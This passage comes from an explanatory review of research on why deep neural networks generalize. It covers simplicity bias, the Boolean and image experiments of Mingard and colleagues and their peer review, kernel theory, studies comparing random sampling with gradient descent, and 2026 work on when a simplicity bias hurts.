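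With squared-error loss, however, ReLU networks also generalized worse at large σ_w. Their prior over functions had hardly changed, so it can't account for the decline. In the *Peer Review File*, the authors attribute this to scale. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as an output moves further to the correct side of zero, so the exact size of the output matters less than it does with squared-error loss, which is lowest at a particular value. In the supplement, they also link the decline to the margin, the distance between an output and the threshold, but one caption associates small margins with small σ_w and another associates them with large σ_w.

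The second caption makes more sense. A ReLU network with ten hidden layers has eleven sets of weights, so without offsets, doubling σ_w multiplies its output by 2^11, or 2,048. If typical outputs are in the thousands, fitting labels of +1 and −1 requires outputs very close to zero, and these carry little information about the signs on unseen inputs. P(f) doesn't reflect this effect because it depends only on the signs.

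A Bayesian explanation could probably still cover the result, but it would need a prior over the network's outputs and a likelihood that depends on their size. Two networks can have almost the same P(f), train on the same data and generalize differently, so P(f) does not fully explain generalization for every loss function. The paper's main text mentions the additional optimizers, losses and activation functions only to report that they "broadly exhibit the same behavior".

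### Handwritten digits and photographs

Mingard and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in images. They trained tanh networks with two to ten hidden layers of 200 units, using 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10, until the networks fitted every training label. These networks are far from the best image classifiers, but they can fit almost any labels, so they can be used to study the first-order question. Test error rose with σ_w and with the number of layers, both of which push tanh networks further into the chaotic regime.

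Lempel-Ziv complexity is not practical for functions of images, so the researchers used the critical sample ratio instead. An image is critical if the network gives a different label to some other point inside a small box around it. The ratio is the fraction of images that are critical, so a high ratio means that many images lie close to a boundary between classes. The researchers randomly drew the parameters of a ten-layer network 20,000 times and evaluated the resulting functions on 1,000 MNIST images. Functions with a high ratio were much more likely with σ_w = 2 than with σ_w = 1.

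To vary the complexity of the target, they randomized some of the training labels. They trained 1,000 networks on 1,000 MNIST images with the original labels, then repeated the experiment with 25% and 50% of the labels corrupted, and tested each network on 1,000 other images. As in the Boolean experiment, the networks with the stronger bias did significantly better with the original labels, and their advantage shrank as corruption increased. (One passage in the supplement describes a different arrangement, with two classes, 10,000 training images and 100 test images, so the exact set-up is not entirely clear.)

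These experiments are much weaker evidence than the Boolean ones. The systems were too big to calculate a likelihood, so there was no predicted posterior to compare with the trained networks. The researchers also didn't count how many functions have each critical sample ratio. Without that count, the experiments cannot test the paper's central claim that the bias offsets the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. The image results fit the paper's explanation, but they would also fit a looser one in which chaotic networks do badly because they treat similar images differently.

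### From networks to nature

Mingard and colleagues end by arguing that if networks do well only on fairly simple targets, then the data they learn well must be fairly simple. In the preprint, they write that "data cannot be too complex". They also suggest that the success of networks across the sciences reflects something deep about the structure of the natural world. In *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor*, a University of Oxford commentary, Ard Louis gives an example from fluid dynamics. A colleague of his had trained a convolutional network that greatly sped up simulations of complex flows, even though countless functions would have fitted the training data while violating the equations of fluid motion.

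The first part of this inference is sound. Only about one in 200 billion possible labelings of 64 unseen inputs agrees with any given predictions on at least 58 of them. If a learner reliably does this well, the data must therefore belong to a very small set that suits it. Showing that the members of this set are simple requires separate evidence, which the measured prior provides for the small Boolean networks.

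The evidence is less direct for real data. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 35 out of 3,072. These figures describe the images, not the rule that assigns their labels. Randomizing the labels makes the rule far more complex without changing the images' dimension. Mingard and colleagues also note that engineers can often remove more than 90% of a trained network's parameters without losing accuracy, which suggests that the learned function has a shorter description than the full network.

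People also tend to keep using networks on problems where they work, which creates a selection effect. Biases other than simplicity could suit the data too. Louis notes that convolutional networks are built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs in an image, and that physical data often have symmetries of this kind. The fluid-dynamics network may have succeeded partly for that reason, and Louis does not cite a measurement of its prior that would separate the effect of this assumption from that of a simplicity bias.

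## Objections in peer review and later tests, 2023 to 2026

The referees also disagreed about how much a small Boolean problem can reveal about neural networks in general. Referee 2 opposed publication in both rounds, calling a ten-layer network with seven input bits "extremely unrealistic" and arguing that the title should have named only that case. Referee 3 preferred the small problem because researchers can control it. The journal then brought in Referee 4, who found the Boolean analysis sound but doubted that the first-order question was still open.

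Mingard and colleagues answered Referee 2 by comparing their system to the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a set of spins that each point up or down. The model omits nearly everything about real materials but still captures the essential features of magnetism. Breiman had asked in 1995 for simplified models of this kind. Mingard and colleagues argued that their small system keeps everything that makes the problem puzzling, including a network that can easily overfit.

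This is a good defence of using a small model to find a mechanism, but it doesn't establish that the same mechanism dominates in large networks. Physicists trust the Ising model partly because very different materials behave alike near the temperature at which they become magnetic. Nobody has shown that simplicity bias matches as exactly across neural networks of different sizes and designs.

The authors also added a larger experiment, with 128 input bits. That gives 2^128 possible inputs, far too many to list a function's outputs and compress them, so Mingard and colleagues chose four targets by their structure:

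- the value of the first bit
- the parity of the first three bits
- the parity of all 128 bits
- random labels

They trained tanh networks with ten layers and 256 units per layer on 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 random inputs, and tested them on 1,024 others. Networks with σ_w = 1 or 2 learned to copy the first bit, and networks with larger σ_w began to do so when they had enough data. As the targets became more complex, they became impossible to learn from this much data. The letter to the referees describes a sharper contrast, in which networks with slightly larger σ_w did not generalize at all.

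The larger experiment's results agree with those of the smaller one, but it tests much less. Nobody can measure P(K) for this system, so the experiment cannot show whether the bias offsets the growing number of complex functions. No learner can predict random labels, so that target does not distinguish good networks from bad ones. Parity over all 128 bits has a very short description, yet the networks could not learn it, which suggests that they favour a narrower kind of simplicity than low Kolmogorov complexity. The experiment addresses the objection about the number of input bits, but not the broader one about realistic architectures and data.

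### Does kernel theory already explain it?

Referee 4 raised a more serious objection. The referee considered the first-order question "relatively well understood" for networks with infinitely wide layers and asked what the paper added. Such networks are equivalent to kernel methods, which predict the label of a new input from the labels of similar training inputs. The network's architecture determines the kernel, which is the formula for similarity.

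Kernel theory splits the target function into basic patterns called eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue that determines how readily the kernel learns it. If a few eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues are enough to build the target, the kernel can learn it from little data. Researchers call this match between target and kernel task-model alignment, and can use it to calculate the generalization error.

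Mingard and colleagues agreed that this work addresses the first-order question, but replied that it shows how to calculate the error without explaining why a particular task and model are aligned. They argued that explaining this also requires considering the functions that the network could have learned but didn't. They had tried to use kernel methods to find such an explanation for continuous functions, but had not succeeded. Referee 4 accepted the revised paper and recommended publication.

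Their reply is only partly convincing. Counting the alternatives adds information, because an alignment score for one task doesn't measure how many other functions fit the data. However, the eigenvalues come from the architecture, so kernel theory also explains part of why a network prefers some functions to others. The Oxford group measured the strength of the bias at σ_w = 1 but did not derive it, so their account also leaves open why the bias is that strong.

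Infinite-width theory leaves out feature learning, which the paper also largely sets aside. The correlations between a hidden layer's responses to different inputs stay fixed while an infinitely wide network trains, but they change in an ordinary network, which lets it build features that suit the task. Mingard and colleagues believe that most second-order improvements come from this. They told the referees about a separate project in which many networks trained to sort data into C classes ended up using only C eigenfunctions in their last layer, although its width allowed many more. Infinitely wide networks use all of them and typically generalize slightly less well. Mingard and colleagues therefore treat feature learning as a second-order effect, but it could matter more on tasks where the main difficulty is identifying the relevant inputs.

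Mingard et al. also set aside biases that the optimizer adds. In linear models, for example, SGD converges to the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two separable classes. They write in the supplement that for SGD to be the first-order explanation of generalization, other ways of fitting the data would have to generalize significantly worse. Other researchers have tested this directly.

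### Random sampling against gradient descent

Guess and check, the simplest alternative to SGD, draws random parameters until a network fits every training label. It samples directly from the posterior of a finite network, so it avoids the Gaussian-process approximation used in the 2021 sampling study. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used it to argue for the volume hypothesis, which is that parameter settings that fit the training data and generalize well take up far more of the parameter space than those that fit it but generalize poorly. SGD would then find good solutions mainly because they are common.

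Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with how Chiang's group had initialized the networks in its comparison. The group drew the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, a wider spread than usual. This made the networks' outputs so large that the loss became tiny once the predicted labels were correct, so SGD almost stopped changing the weights.

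Peleg and Hein repeated the test with small convolutional networks that classified MNIST digits as 0 or 7, using 16 training images. They collected 2,000 networks with each method. Guess and check averaged 82.8% test accuracy. SGD averaged 83.6% from the wide initial weights but 96.3% from a standard initialization. When they trained the guess-and-check networks further with SGD, nearly all of them improved.

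The improvement seems to come from larger margins. After SGD has fitted every label, it keeps pushing the outputs further from the threshold, whereas random sampling accepts any network that gets the labels right, however narrowly. Widening the networks increased the margins and the accuracy under SGD but made little difference under random sampling. Adding layers consistently lowered accuracy under random sampling and either lowered it or left it unchanged under SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

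They used at most 32 training images because guess and check quickly becomes impractical as images are added. If a network's labels were coin flips, matching 32 of them would take about four billion draws on average.

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used molecular dynamics, a simulation method from physics, to estimate how much of the parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the most common networks often generalized at least as well as networks trained with SGD. The published version (2026) reports a larger advantage in narrower networks.

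Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, proposed that the two studies got conflicting results because they used different amounts of training data. They tested training set sizes between those two, using networks in which every weight is +1 or −1. Their basic network had about 76,000 weights and sorted images into ten classes.

They used the Wang-Landau algorithm to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm moves through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is. It accepts moves toward rare combinations more readily than moves toward common ones. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give their relative frequencies. The longest run took 645 hours.

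The table gives the test accuracy of the basic network. The random-sampling figure is the most common accuracy among networks that fit every training label. Gradient descent uses all the training images at each step, while SGD uses small batches.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
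| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, the gap between gradient descent and random sampling fell from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues found a similar decline in most of their comparisons, but with a deeper network on MNIST, the gap grew from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 points with 600.

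The gap in accuracy between two methods, measured in percentage points, tends to shrink as both approach 100%, so comparing their errors is also useful. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The accuracy gaps are therefore weaker evidence that the two methods converge than they appear.

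These experiments also do not settle the earlier conflict. Gradient descent still had a clear advantage with 600 images, the largest training set tested, so the experiments never reached a point where random sampling did equally well, a result Yang and colleagues had often found. The studies also selected networks differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss, which in classification usually means outputs well clear of the threshold, while the other two studies required only correct labels.

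These results support the Oxford group's first-order claim fairly well. An unbiased learner would classify about 10% of the test images correctly. Typical random networks that fitted 600 MNIST images classified 75% correctly, without gradient descent. The architecture alone therefore provides most of the improvement over chance.

The tests give less support to the assumption that SGD picks functions roughly as random sampling does. With 600 MNIST images, gradient descent had less than half the error of random sampling, a difference that is hard to dismiss as a second-order effect. The gap may close with more data. In the 2021 study, which used 10,000 images, SGD and the Gaussian process had nearly equal errors, but the task was easier, with only two classes, and the Gaussian process is an infinite-width approximation.

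Pakman and colleagues did not test whether simplicity makes the random networks generalize, since they did not measure the complexity of the functions or vary the strength of the simplicity bias. Networks with two-valued weights may also have a different prior from ordinary ones. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, because whether a solution generalizes well depends on both the target and the network.

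### When a simplicity bias hurts

The Oxford experiments did not test a simplicity bias that was too strong, only one that was too weak. In the supplement, Mingard and colleagues mention work on networks that miss complex patterns or rely on shortcuts, which are simple cues that work on the sample data but fail elsewhere. They treat excessive simplicity as mainly a second-order problem. Studies from 2026 show more clearly when it matters.

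In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on noisy bit strings. They computed each label from the original string, then flipped each bit with a fixed probability before showing the string to the network. They tested whether the network had learned the rule for clean strings. They measured simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of bits in an input that would change the output if flipped on their own.

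Transformers did well when the rule was the parity of a few bits, or the majority value among an odd number of bits. They beat LSTMs, an older type of network with a weaker simplicity bias. But they usually failed on randomly chosen functions of a few bits, even when their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible.

Suppose the label is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.25. If the noisy bits are 111, the original bits were also 111 with probability 0.75³, or about 0.42, so the label is more likely to be 0. For every other noisy pattern, a label of 0 is even more likely. The best rule for noisy strings is therefore to always predict 0, which is simpler than the true rule but wrong for clean strings where all three bits are 1. Parity doesn't have this problem because an even number of flips is always more likely than an odd number,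 so the true rule remains the best prediction.

In this example, any learner that minimized its errors on noisy strings would choose the constant rule, so simplicity bias is not the main cause of the failure. The bias matters more when a simple rule and the true rule predict the noisy labels almost equally well. LSTMs also failed to learn reliably from noisy inputs, so weakening the bias is not enough to solve the problem.

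*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) studied errors in the labels instead. Networks had to learn the parity of half the bits in a string without being told which half. Transformers handled wrong labels better than multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which often memorized them. MLPs are plain networks like those in the Oxford experiments. With correct labels, however, MLPs benefited more from extra data on long strings, and they reliably learned the rule for 22-bit strings from 80,000 examples.

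Paren also gave both kinds of network a choice of cues. Five short parities each matched the label 60% of the time, and a sixth parity always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network generally struggled to use the reliable cue when it spanned ten or more bits. With unlimited new examples, the MLPs improved, but the Transformers often got worse.

Paren attributes the difference to the Transformers' stronger simplicity bias, but slow training also contributes. In a test with 80,000 clean examples of 18-bit strings, a Transformer reached only 51% accuracy on its training data. With ten times as many training steps, it learned the rule perfectly. The Transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs and used different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bias.

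These parities are hard for networks to learn but easy to describe. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 bits out of 22, so about 20 bits of information can identify the right one. A learner whose prior closely followed Kolmogorov complexity might need only a few dozen labels, not thousands. Either the networks' prior gives these functions much less probability than their short descriptions suggest, or gradient-based training has trouble finding them.

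How much a simplicity bias hurts can also depend on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For N examples, the expected cost of using a rule p is, apart from a constant,

L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per label, while a better rule takes 400 bits and needs 0.1. The shortcut requires fewer bits in total up to 1,500 examples, after which the better rule requires fewer.

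Bayes' rule leads to a similar sum if P(f) falls as 2^−K. But in the Oxford group's Boolean experiments, a function is ruled out if it gets even one training label wrong, so a simpler function can't make up for a poorer fit.

Marty and colleagues tested their prediction on coloured MNIST digits, where networks had to tell small digits from large ones. In one version, a bias toward simplicity was harmful because it favoured colour, a simple but unreliable cue, until more data made the networks switch to the digit's shape. In another, each image carried a small watermark that predicted the label well but required the network to memorize many patterns. The bias protected the networks from relying on the watermark, which would fail on images from a new source, but more data eventually made them abandon the shape for it.

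The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, which is strong evidence for the trade-off but weaker evidence for any independent measure of simplicity. Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) from how quickly networks learned each cue on its own, so a "simple" cue in their experiments is one that networks learn from few examples.
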